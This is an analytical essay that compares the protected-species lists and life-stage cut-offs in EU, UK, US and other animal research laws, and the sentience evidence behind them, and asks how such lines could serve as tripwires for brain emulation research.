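# Species lines in animal research law as templates for brain emulation tripwires

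## Species lines, brain emulations and tripwires

A laboratory in the European Union needs permission from a designated authority before running a painful experiment on an octopus, but Union law requires no permission for the same experiment on a crab. *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which governs the use of animals in science, applies only to live vertebrates other than humans and to live cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). It does not cover decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps.

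A species line is the boundary in a statute between the animal groups it protects and those it does not. The name is slightly loose, because the boundary can also depend on an animal's stage of development. For example, the directive covers a fish larva once it feeds independently.

The directive regulates procedures on protected animals. A procedure is any use of a listed animal for science or teaching that may cause it pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that caused by inserting a needle in accordance with good veterinary practice. The use need not be invasive, and it still counts as a procedure if the animal is anaesthetised. Researchers may carry out procedures only within a project that the authority has approved beforehand, after weighing the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefit. A researcher who plans to inject an irritant into an octopus's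 arm must therefore apply for approval and may be refused, whereas the directive requires no approval to inject the same irritant into a crab's leg.

The legislators justified including the octopus by citing, in the preamble, scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm, but they gave no reason for leaving out the crab.

### Sentience, and how much evidence is enough

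Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain and pleasure. In *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about how to act when nobody is sure who has this capacity, the philosopher Birch (2024) explains the underlying idea of experience with the example of a child running after a ball. The child has a point of view, which includes smells, colours, bodily sensations and emotions, while the ball feels nothing, although physics can describe its path across the field. A being can have such experiences without being clever or able to reflect on them.

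Nobody can observe another creature's experiences directly, so laws about sentience have to rely on evidence that falls short of proof. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system. It must also be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. The second condition matters a good deal for software, because a system might have a fair chance of being sentient and still fail to be a candidate if nobody knows enough about it to say what would hurt or help it.

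An investigation priority is a system that is not a candidate but could plausibly become one with further research. Human activity must also already affect it in ways that might call for precautions if it became a candidate.

On Birch's account, if a system is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with adult octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, adult insects, and the suborder of decapods that includes crabs. He classes nematode worms, spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities. Neither label establishes that a creature feels anything, and neither brings a ban. Birch offers these classifications as proposals for public debate, and other people may sort the animals differently. If he is roughly right, though, octopuses,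 crabs and adult fruit flies belong in the same class, yet European research law protects only the octopuses.

### How researchers build a brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, divides the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building and running the model.

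The recording has to happen while the animal is alive. One common method is to genetically engineer its neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. In mice this can follow about a million neurons at once, but the signal is slow and misses many of the individual electrical pulses, or spikes, by which neurons communicate. Implanted electrodes detect spikes with millisecond precision but sample far fewer cells. Every method limits coverage, speed, duration or the animal's freedom to move. Even in the nematode *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, the best recordings capture about half.

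After the animal dies, researchers fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron across sections, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Electron microscopy shows which cells touch, but little of the molecular detail, such as the types of receptor at each junction, that helps determine how strongly one cell acts on another.

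Programmers build the model by representing each neuron with equations. In simple models, a digital neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, while in detailed ones the equations track the channels through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane. Both kinds contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing or how strong a given connection is. Researchers tune these numbers until the digital neurons behave like the ones they recorded. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the numbers from the wiring, which leaves many of them uncertain.

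Researchers can then test the running model in two ways. They can check whether it predicts recordings held back from the tuning, or they can connect it to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sights and smells, and compare its movements with the animal's. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers by Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, describes, for example, how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons of a fly model and let the activity spread through the wiring of the whole brain. The resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though with most of the virtual brain silenced.

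### Simulation and emulation

The difference between "simulation" and "emulation" matters here, though people use the words interchangeably, usually without harm. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. They call it an emulation if it matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at whatever level of biological detail its makers have chosen.

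Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none to retrieve. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, and a vast number of different brains could have produced the same pages. Schons makes a related comparison with aircraft. An aeroplane flies without copying a bird's feathers and muscles, and language models similarly produce human-sounding sentences without copying the brain.

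Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company says it connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual fly body and produced several behaviours. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint, released two weeks later, in which a network based on a worm's connectome drove the body of a digital fly. If a worm's wiring can move a fly's body, a video of a walking fly does not establish that the fly's own wiring is producing the movement. Eon's model may still be a good one, but the video is not enough to tell.

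The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" leaves open which details a faithful emulation needs, and nobody yet knows. Neurons and their connections are the obvious ones, but hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the rewiring that comes with learning may also be necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues have therefore proposed a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation", that a model must meet to count as an emulation. They grade models on seven properties, including the accuracy of the connectome, the share of neurons included and the capacity of connections to change. A model that meets the baseline may still be a poor likeness. Its fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour and internal activity match those of the biological brain, is a separate matter of degree. Their survey expressly leaves aside whether an emulation of any fidelity could feel something.

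### Tripwires, and why one might name a species

A tripwire is a milestone fixed in advance that, once crossed, brings into force a rule requiring, for example, a review, a licence or a halt. The idea has mostly been developed in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay if they are not ready. In the worked example, the model can coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the protections include storing it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

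Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, since the second group expects it to require little beyond some testing. The hard part is the testing, because a model may look incapable until somebody prompts it more skilfully, or look capable only because it has memorised similar problems. A well-made commitment therefore includes a buffer, so that its protections take effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

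A tripwire for brain emulations cannot simply reuse the thresholds from AI policy, because those concern what a system can do to people, and a perfect emulation of a mouse could do about as much as a mouse. Birch argues that emulated animal brains could become sentient without displaying impressive intelligence, and he wants precautions to follow the markers of sentience instead. He also holds that regulation of possibly sentient AI should run ahead of the risks that current technology poses, which is a reason to set a threshold before anyone gets near it. But a threshold needs a scale, and we have no way to measure sentience directly.

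Species offer a ready-made scale, because emulation research moves from one organism to the next, roughly in order of size: *C. elegans* with its 300 or so neurons, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly with about 140,000, the mouse with 70 million, and the human with 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues arrange their survey by organism, and they recommend working out in the smallest animals which biological details matter before anyone pays to emulate a mammal. That step may not be far off. Writing for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, Muir (2026) reports in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. Eon, a start-up, plans to emulate a mouse within two, though start-ups' targets tend to be optimistic. Schons thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years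 for $100 million. A 2023 estimate had put the time at up to 17 years and the cost of proofreading alone at $7 billion or more.

Legislators have already sorted species in order to protect them, which suggests a rule for brain emulation in which researchers would stop, or seek review, before the first mammal. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* draws the same boundary. It argues that emulated worms and insects will trouble few people, since even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on research with invertebrates, and that the real question arises with the first mammal. This may be right as a forecast of public concern, but it overlooks much of the law. European law also protects fish and octopuses, so a rule that followed it would take effect well before anybody emulated a mouse.

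A tripwire set at the first emulation of a species also needs to specify how much of the animal the emulation must reproduce. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Schons reports that they extrapolated its wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fraction of its normal connections. By neuron count, the model would have crossed any mammal tripwire and the human one as well, though it hardly qualifies as an emulation.

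### What a tripwire would borrow

A species line combines a list of animals, a body of evidence about what those animals can feel, and a set of duties for anyone who uses them. Each of these may or may not carry over to software, and one could carry over without the others.

The list would not cover an emulation, because the directive applies to "live" animals and a program is not one. The directive also requires researchers to replace live animals with other methods wherever a scientifically satisfactory one exists, so an emulated rat would at present look like a way of complying with the law. Observations of injured octopuses are evidence about an emulated octopus only if whatever explains them in the animal is also present in the model. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, thinks it safer to assume that it might be. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed judging the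 treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, and its default, as Ars Technica reports it, is to treat an emulation like the corresponding animal unless there is evidence against doing so. As for the duties, an authority could weigh the harms and benefits of an emulation project before it starts, much as it does for an octopus, but someone would first have to decide what in a running program is equivalent to a needle.

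## Which animals and life stages the laws protect

The European Union's research directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods (Article 1(3)). The vertebrates are mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and the preamble mentions cyclostomes (jawless fish such as lampreys) to make clear that they are included. The directive does not cover bees, spiders, fruit flies or crabs.

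Among vertebrates, the law protects larvae once they feed independently and mammalian foetuses from the last third of their normal development. The article sets no minimum stage for cephalopods.

To apply this list, a laboratory needs to know what the animal is, how old it is and whether it is alive. The laboratory does not have to judge whether the animal can feel pain, because legislators decided that for the whole group in advance.

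### The two British lists

Britain has one list of protected animals for experiments and another for government policy, and crabs are only on the policy list. The list for experiments, in section 1 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, covers all living vertebrates other than humans and all living cephalopods.

British law extended protection to cephalopods in two stages. According to *Octopus*, a page by Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that explains the use of animals in science, the common octopus was protected in 1993, after the authorities considered evidence about its nervous system and its potential capacity for pain. The other cephalopods followed in 2013, when Britain, then an EU member state, had to bring its law into line with the directive. The 2013 change was small in practice. In *Consultation on options for transposition of European Directive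 2010/63/EU* (2012), the Home Office estimated that fewer than ten cephalopod projects were under way at any time, involving 12 to 20 people, and that bringing them into the regulatory system would cost about £50,000 in total.

The second list is in section 5 of the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which defines an animal as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc and any decapod crustacean. This act concerns how ministers take account of animal welfare when they make policy, and does not license experiments. A crab in the UK therefore counts as a sentient animal when ministers make fisheries policy, but the 1986 act does not protect it in experiments.

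Ministers could close the gap without a new act of Parliament. Under the 1986 act, the Secretary of State can add any kind of invertebrate by order. The 2022 act gives ministers a similar power over its own list, if both Houses approve the draft. The directive is harder to change. Its preamble lists the parts that the European Commission may amend by itself, such as the standards of care and the list of species that laboratories must obtain from breeders. It does not include the list of protected animals, so adding crabs would presumably take new legislation.

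The 1986 act also defines "living", which the directive's opening articles do not. An animal continues to live until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. The act therefore covers a mouse whose brain is to be emulated while researchers record its neurons, but under the act the mouse is no longer living long before anyone runs a model of its brain.

The laws also protect some listed animals more than others. Under the directive, researchers may use monkeys for fewer purposes than other vertebrates, and great apes only if a member state invokes a special safeguard clause. The preamble cites primates' genetic closeness to humans and their social skills, as well as public concern about them. When Britain revised its act, the Home Office decided to keep special protection for cats, dogs and horses because it thought this essential to public confidence, without arguing that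 a dog can suffer more than a pig.

### The United States

American law departs much further from the evidence on sentience. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and any other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture determines are used in research. It therefore excludes fish, frogs and octopuses. It also excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* when they are bred for research.

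That last exclusion began as an administrative decision. The Department of Agriculture, which enforces the act, had left rats, mice and birds out of its regulations since the early 1970s. An animal-protection foundation sued, and in 2000 the department settled by agreeing to start drafting rules for them. Congress stopped that process in the 2002 farm bill by adopting an amendment from Senator Jesse Helms that wrote the exclusion into the act's definition of "animal", so the department could no longer remove it.

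The act protects a laboratory hamster but not the laboratory mouse in the next cage, and it is hard to see what difference between the two animals could justify this. The exclusion does not cover every house mouse, because one caught in the wild was not "bred for use in research." The list would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge which brains might be sentient or which brain emulations need review, especially since the mouse is the mammal that emulation researchers most want to emulate.

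Purpose also matters for farm animals. In *The Pig-Brain-Sized Loophole in Neuroscience Research*, a student note in a Stanford law journal, Robertson points out that a pig can lose the act's protection by being livestock raised for food or by being used in agricultural rather than biomedical research. Her main example is a Yale experiment, published in 2019, in which researchers took the brains of 32 pigs four hours after slaughter and pumped a blood substitute through them. Some cellular activity returned. The researchers had added chemicals to suppress neural activity and had anaesthetics ready in case signs of consciousness appeared, but none did. Robertson explains that the experiment was legal because the pigs were livestock, not laboratory animals.

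The Yale experiment is hard to classify under any law that covers only "live" animals. The pigs were dead by the ordinary standards of a slaughterhouse, yet the scientists prepared for the possibility that their brains might experience something. Britain's test would be no easier to apply, because someone would have to decide whether a pig's circulation has "permanently" ceased when a pump can restart the flow through its brain.

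A separate American policy has a much simpler definition of an animal. Institutions that take research money from the Public Health Service, the group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health, must follow its policy on laboratory animals. According to NIH (2026), the policy covers any live vertebrate used or intended for use in research, testing or training, including mice, rats, birds and fish. A mouse in a university laboratory with a federal grant therefore has protection that a mouse in a privately funded company may lack. Neither American definition includes octopuses.

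### Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand

Some countries protect more kinds of animals than the directive does. Norway's Animal Welfare Act, which took effect in 2010, covers mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish, decapods, squid, octopuses and honey bees, which are the only insects on any of the lists compared here. But the act is a general welfare law, and Norway implements the EU directive through a separate regulation on experiments. The act's coverage of honey bees does not by itself show that researchers need a permit to experiment on them.

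The Swiss Animal Welfare Act applies to vertebrates and lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decide which invertebrates to add, guided by scientific findings about their sentience. The Council's Animal Protection Ordinance adds cephalopods and walking decapods, a group that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish but not most shrimps and prawns.

New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 lists the invertebrates it protects: octopus, squid, crab, lobster and crayfish. Cuttlefish and prawns are not on the list, but the government can add other animals by order. The act also governs research, so crabs in New Zealand laboratories have legal protection that crabs in British or French laboratories lack.

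The table compares the lists. The two general welfare laws that cover invertebrates most broadly, Britain's 2022 act and Norway's, have the weakest direct connection to laboratory research.

| Law | Vertebrates | Invertebrates | Youngest stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2010/63 | All except humans | Cephalopods | Mammals: last third of development. Larvae: independent feeding |
| UK Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | All except humans | Cephalopods | Mammals, birds and reptiles: after two-thirds of gestation or incubation. Others: independent feeding. Cephalopods: after the embryonic stage |
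| UK Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | All except humans | Cephalopods, decapods | Not defined |
| US Animal Welfare Act | Warm-blooded animals, without research-bred rats, mice and birds and many farm animals | None | Not defined |
| US Public Health Service policy | All except humans | None | Fish: hatching |
| Norway, Animal Welfare Act | All except humans | Decapods, squid, octopuses, honey bees | Stages with senses as developed as a living animal's |
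| Switzerland, Animal Welfare Act and ordinance | All except humans | Cephalopods, walking decapods | Set by ordinance |
| New Zealand, Animal Welfare Act 1999 | All except humans | Octopus, squid, crab, lobster, crayfish | Mammals, birds and reptiles: last half of development. Other larvae: not covered |

### Why the last third

The right-hand column varies the most. The directive's preamble justifies the last-third rule by citing scientific evidence that mammal foetuses at that stage are at increased risk of pain, suffering and distress, which may also harm their later development.

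British law used to protect animals from halfway through gestation, earlier than the directive does. In 2011 the government had to choose between the two dates. The Home Office, in *Consultation on options for the transposition of European Directive 2010/63/EU* (2011), favoured the later one, relying on work by Mellor and colleagues on the onset of awareness in lambs and chicks. The argument was that a foetus may already have the nerve pathways that carry pain signals, but it does not suffer unless it is conscious, and it does not become conscious until some time after its first breath. The Home Office placed spontaneous breathing beyond the last third of gestation in all species, and concluded that starting protection at two-thirds of gestation instead of half would not harm any animal's welfare.

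This argument goes further than the Home Office needed. If consciousness begins only after the first breath, a foetus does not suffer even the day before birth, and the law could start at birth. The directive's preamble, however, treats late foetuses as being at real risk of suffering. We could reconcile the two by reading the last third of gestation as a safety margin, in which the law protects foetuses because the science might be wrong. This reading seems sensible, but neither the preamble nor the consultation paper states it.

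The fraction is also crude, as the Home Office recognised. Two-thirds of the way through gestation, the foetuses of guinea pigs and farm animals are much more developed than those of mice, cats and dogs. A rule that tracked the development of the nervous system would need a different point in gestation for each species. The single fraction is convenient because anyone who knows the date of conception and the usual length of gestation can work out when the law begins to apply.

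In the consultation, animal protection groups wanted to keep the halfway threshold, but the Home Office thought they had given no substantive evidence that the two-thirds threshold was inadequate. Animal welfare groups and scientific organisations supported the change. The UK Government's *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) therefore replaced "half" with "two-thirds of".

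### Birds, reptiles and cephalopods before hatching

The directive protects only mammals before birth, so a chick is covered once it hatches. Britain's act protects birds from two-thirds of the way through incubation, which is day 14 of 21 for a hen's egg. The laws differ largely because British law already protected unhatched birds and reptiles, from halfway through incubation, before the directive, and its Article 2 let member states keep stricter rules that were in force on 9 November 2010.

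In its 2011 paper, the Home Office said it was inclined to stop protecting unhatched birds and reptiles unless somebody produced evidence that they could be conscious and feel pain before hatching. Almost everyone who responded on this point wanted to keep the protection, and several supplied evidence for protecting the last third of development. The Home Office changed its mind and gave birds and reptiles the same cut-off as mammals. Protection still began later than under the halfway rule, so a large number of procedures on eggs were no longer regulated.

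The Home Office relied on Article 2, which lets member states keep stricter protection for "animals falling within the scope" of the directive, although unhatched birds do not obviously fall within it. The list also depended on timing, because a member state with no rule on eggs in November 2010 could not have used Article 2 to introduce one later.

Cephalopods raise a similar but smaller question, because the directive covers "live cephalopods" without saying whether that includes embryos in eggs. Animal protection groups suggested that Britain protect cephalopods from the point of independent feeding, which begins immediately after hatching in octopuses and squid and about three days after hatching in cuttlefish. The Home Office agreed, but the regulations that followed exclude a cephalopod only "in its embryonic form". A cuttlefish that has hatched but not yet started to feed would have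 been unprotected under the rule the Home Office announced, but is probably protected under the regulations, unless "embryonic form" is read to include hatched animals.

### When a zebrafish starts to feed

Both the directive and the British act protect fish from the stage when they feed independently. Before that, a larva lives off the yolk its mother supplied. Zebrafish are the hard case, because laboratories use them in very large numbers and many experiments take place in the first few days of life.

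Feeding has no single clear starting point, so biologists look at whether the gut and swim bladder have developed, how much yolk remains, how well the larva swims and whether it has taken in food. By about 120 hours, or 5 days post fertilisation (dpf), the yolk is running out and most zebrafish larvae can hunt. The directive gives no number of days, and authorities have interpreted its wording differently, but 5 dpf has become the usual cutoff. Norecopa's *Legislation on fish research*, a guide from Norway's platform for the welfare of research animals, describes it as the common boundary for zebrafish.

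The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, takes the same view. It has helped to validate a test in which laboratories expose zebrafish embryos to a chemical for up to 96 hours and then check under a microscope for signs of death, such as a missing heartbeat. It holds that the test falls outside the directive because zebrafish embryos do not start to feed independently before five days. The UK Government also uses 5 dpf in its now archived guidance, *Use of Standard Genetically Altered (GA) zebrafish (Danio rerio) breeding protocols*, but only for zebrafish kept under standard conditions at 28°C. It notes that the age depends on species and temperature. Fish develop more slowly in cooler water, so a larva of the same age may not yet be feeding.

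In the United States the line falls two days earlier. Under the federal funding policy, a fish counts as a live vertebrate animal once it hatches, about 72 hours after fertilisation for zebrafish. A four-day-old zebrafish is therefore an animal in a federally funded American laboratory but usually not yet in a European one. NIH cautions against reading much into hatching, because a newly hatched zebrafish still lives on its yolk and is not developmentally similar to a newborn mammal. One argument for waiting until 8 dpf, at least before applying the rules on humane killing, is that a larva in its first week can react to simple stimuli but its brain cannot yet make them unpleasant.

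The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which lobbies for laboratories and so is not a neutral source, reports that a European Commission discussion paper proposed lowering the age at which zebrafish larvae count as feeding, and so gain protection, from 120 hours to 72. EARA and a society of zebrafish researchers replied that the paper's scientific assumptions were wrong. By EARA's account, the Commission accepted this and kept the existing guideline. The change would have mattered far more to laboratories than adding every species of squid, because EARA says it would have brought millions of larvae under regulation.

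These cut-offs also change what researchers do. The Joint Research Centre expects the embryo test to reduce the number of older fish used in toxicity testing, and counts this as a benefit. The Home Office similarly welcomed the prospect that its two-thirds rule would encourage scientists to use earlier foetuses, which it regarded as non-sentient. Moving work to just before the cut-off spares animals that might have suffered if the cut-off is in the right place, but if it is too late, the rule steers experiments towards animals that can suffer and that nobody is required to protect. The same would be true of a tripwire for brain emulations, because developers could stop just short of the milestone it named.

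### Younger forms that will live on

Under Article 1(4), the directive also applies to a vertebrate that has not yet reached the cut-off if the researchers will allow it to live beyond that stage and what they do to it is likely to cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm after that point.

Suppose a researcher gives a two-day-old zebrafish embryo a drug that will deform its spine. The directive does not apply if she ends the experiment on the fourth day, but it applies from the start if she plans to raise the fish to adulthood and the deformity is likely to be painful, even though the embryo may feel nothing when she gives the drug. The preamble says that a procedure on an early mammalian foetus can also cause suffering later if the foetus is allowed to develop.

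Similarly, the definition of a procedure includes anything a researcher does that is meant to produce, or may well produce, an animal born or hatched in a painful condition. Creating a strain of mice that will develop painful tumours, for example, can be a procedure before any sick mouse exists. The directive therefore sometimes applies before there is a creature that can suffer, because of what the researcher intends to bring about. Of the features on the list, this is probably the one that applies most naturally to people planning to build a brain.

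### The conflict between British definitions

Britain's two lists are part of a wider inconsistency in how its laws define "animal". The 2022 act created an Animal Sentience Committee to advise on how government policy affects animal welfare. The committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) compares the definitions in ten British laws and concludes that the discrepancies are "unjustifiable on scientific grounds". It also argues on principle that all animals deemed sentient should receive equivalent protection, however humans use them.

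Some of the differences are odd. The rules on veterinary medicines count bees as animals. The act that governs veterinary surgeons does not count salmon as animals, at least as the profession's regulator reads it, so people with no veterinary qualification may diagnose and treat them. The rules on the welfare of farmed animals in England exclude all fish, including farmed ones.

The committee's main example is decapods in research. Because the 1986 act does not cover them, scientists can subject crabs and lobsters to painful procedures without a licence, training in handling the animals, an ethical review or an assessment of whether the benefits justify the harm. Cefas, a government laboratory, runs intermittent research programmes on decapods and does not have to report the numbers, according to its *Annual statistics for regulated scientific procedures performed on protected animals 2024*.

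"Unjustifiable on scientific grounds" is too strong for the whole collection. The Dangerous Wild Animals Act, for instance, lists spiders and scorpions because they can hurt people, so its list need not match one based on the capacity to suffer. The charge is much more convincing against the 1986 act, because Parliament wrote that act to limit pain and suffering in laboratories. The evidence that led Parliament to recognise crabs as sentient in 2022 also applies to crabs in laboratories.

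The committee recommends that the other laws refer to the definition in the 2022 act, so that a single amendment would update them all. This would bring decapods into the 1986 act, but it wouldn't settle the age at which protection starts, because the 2022 act has no life-stage rule. A policy adviser can work without one, but a licensing authority has to know whether a newly hatched lobster larva counts. When a larva might become sentient is a separate question from whether an adult is. The 1986 act does allow ministers to set a separate starting age for any invertebrate they add.

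Meredith and Hawkins (2026) wrote the text as an opinion. The committee's chair sent it to a parliamentary committee in February and noted that it was not a formal report requiring a government response. The Home Office had already issued a call for evidence on decapods in 2023. At the end of May 2026, the official text of section 1 of the 1986 act still covered only vertebrates and cephalopods and showed no amendments waiting to take effect.

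## The evidence behind the lists and what legislators did with it

In 2008 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed a directive on animal research that covered crabs and lobsters as well as octopuses and squid. The directive that passed in 2010 kept the octopuses and squid but left out the crabs and lobsters, although the Commission's scientific advisers had found signs of pain in both groups. In Britain in 2021, another group of scientists considered much the same question, and the government added both crabs and octopuses to a bill at the same time.

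### The 2005 opinion

The EU's previous law on animal experiments, from 1986, covered only vertebrates. While revising it, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency that advises on animal welfare as well as food, for a scientific opinion. EFSA (2005) published the opinion on 22 December that year. Much of it concerned laboratory practice. For example, EFSA recommended humane methods of killing and suggested that breeders keep supplying some of the most commonly used species. But the Commission had also asked whether animals outside the existing law could feel pain and distress.

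EFSA's panel of animal welfare experts applied seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991, according to the later British study, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021). Four of the criteria concern anatomy: pain receptors, higher brain centres, nerve pathways between the two, and opioid receptors in the nervous system. The other three concern behaviour: whether painkillers change the animal's responses, whether it reacts to injury much as a human would, and whether it learns to avoid a painful experience.

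The panel recommended protecting both cephalopods and decapods. Its evidence on decapods was strongest for the large "walking" kinds, such as crabs and lobsters, which it said had "a pain system" and "considerable learning ability". Those phrases come from European Parliament (2009), a committee report on the draft directive, and became important in the argument over how many decapods to include.

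### How the crabs dropped out

The Commission published its proposal on 5 November 2008, almost three years after the opinion. The European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2008), an official summary, describes it as extending the law to "specific invertebrate species". The proposal named those species in an annex and also covered their independently feeding larvae. According to its preamble, including them was "necessary" because there was scientific evidence that they might be able to feel pain.

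The Parliament's agriculture committee then proposed several changes to the draft in April 2009. It wanted to limit the decapods to crabs and lobsters, because the EFSA panel had described complex behaviour and a pain system only in the large walking decapods. It also proposed softening the preamble to say that including invertebrates was "desirable", and only "where there is" evidence. The committee said the original wording would have covered very large numbers of animals whose welfare would not benefit from regulation.

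Some of the committee's other reasons had little to do with what animals feel. Neil Parish, who drafted its report, argued that requiring prior approval for all projects, including those on invertebrates, would severely hamper research and put the EU at a competitive disadvantage. The Commission had also wanted to protect the late embryos of all vertebrates, but the committee limited this to mammals. It pointed out that some fish and amphibians produce more than 10,000 young per female, so recording them all would take a vast amount of work and make the statistics meaningless. The concern about paperwork is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether a late fish embryo can suffer. The committee also deleted the reference to invertebrate larvae, which may be why the final directive sets no minimum age for cephalopods.

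The Parliament's environment committee welcomed the addition of invertebrates without these reservations. The full Parliament adopted its position on 5 May 2009 by 540 votes to 66, with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, 2009). The adopted text kept the agriculture committee's softer preamble.

When the EU adopted the final act on 22 September 2010, the annex of invertebrates was gone and cephalopods were the only invertebrates still covered. The European Parliament's summary of the act, *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010), cites scientific evidence that cephalopods can feel pain but does not explain why decapods are missing. The Commission's draft had listed more invertebrates but made a weaker claim about the evidence, referring only to a "potential" ability.

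Legislators must have dropped the crabs during the seventeen months after the committee's report, presumably while the Parliament was negotiating with national governments. The evidence alone does not explain this, because the committee had already used it to remove the less-studied decapods and had kept crabs and lobsters. The burden of regulating invertebrate research is a more likely explanation, since the committee had complained about it and had used similar reasoning to exclude fish embryos. But this is an inference from one committee's arguments, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

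### Eight criteria for sentience

Britain had protected the common octopus in experiments since 1993. The year before, the chairman of the Animal Procedures Committee, which advised the government, wrote that the evidence was insufficient to conclude "with any certainty" that cephalopods could feel pain, but he wanted to give the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

After Britain left the EU, the government faced a broader form of the question. It had promised a new law on animal sentience and had to decide which animals to cover. It commissioned a review from the London School of Economics (LSE), where Birch and colleagues examined more than 300 studies of cephalopods and decapods.

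The reviewers began by replacing the 1991 criteria, which they thought better suited to vertebrates. One of the old criteria required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with different chemicals. Another counted any reaction to injury that resembled a human's, which was too easy to meet. People pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel the pain, so a similar reflex in a crab is poor evidence that the crab feels pain. The reviewers also worried that an animal could meet the avoidance criterion just by becoming more sensitive after repeated injury, which jellyfish and sea anemones can do without a central nervous system.

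The new sentience criteria are:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli such as extreme heat or a cut.
2. It has brain regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm, in a way that fits the idea that they relieve pain.
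5. It makes flexible trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward.
6. It protects an injury in a way that depends on where the injury is, for example by tending or guarding the wound.
7. It learns to associate a harmful stimulus with a neutral one, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Becoming more or less sensitive through repetition does not count.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to prefer the place where it received one.

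Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any on the evidence the reviewers knew of. The criteria therefore at least separate the animals that people already largely agree about, but nobody has an independent measure of sentience for checking the cases in between.

### From confidence levels to a grade

For each criterion, the reviewers recorded how confident they were that a group of animals met it. "Very high" means the evidence left no reasonable doubt. "High" means they were convinced but some doubt remained, and "medium" means they had concerns about the evidence's reliability. "Low" means there was little evidence either way, while "very low" and "no confidence" mean the evidence was seriously inadequate or missing.

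The reviewers then counted only the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence. They treated seven or eight as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. With one or none, they considered sentience unknown, or unlikely if good research had shown that the animals fail the other criteria.

The reviewers also advise legislators to treat animals that meet five or more criteria as sentient in law. They say it may still be reasonable to protect animals that meet three or four, for instance if the evidence is stronger for their close relatives.

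| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
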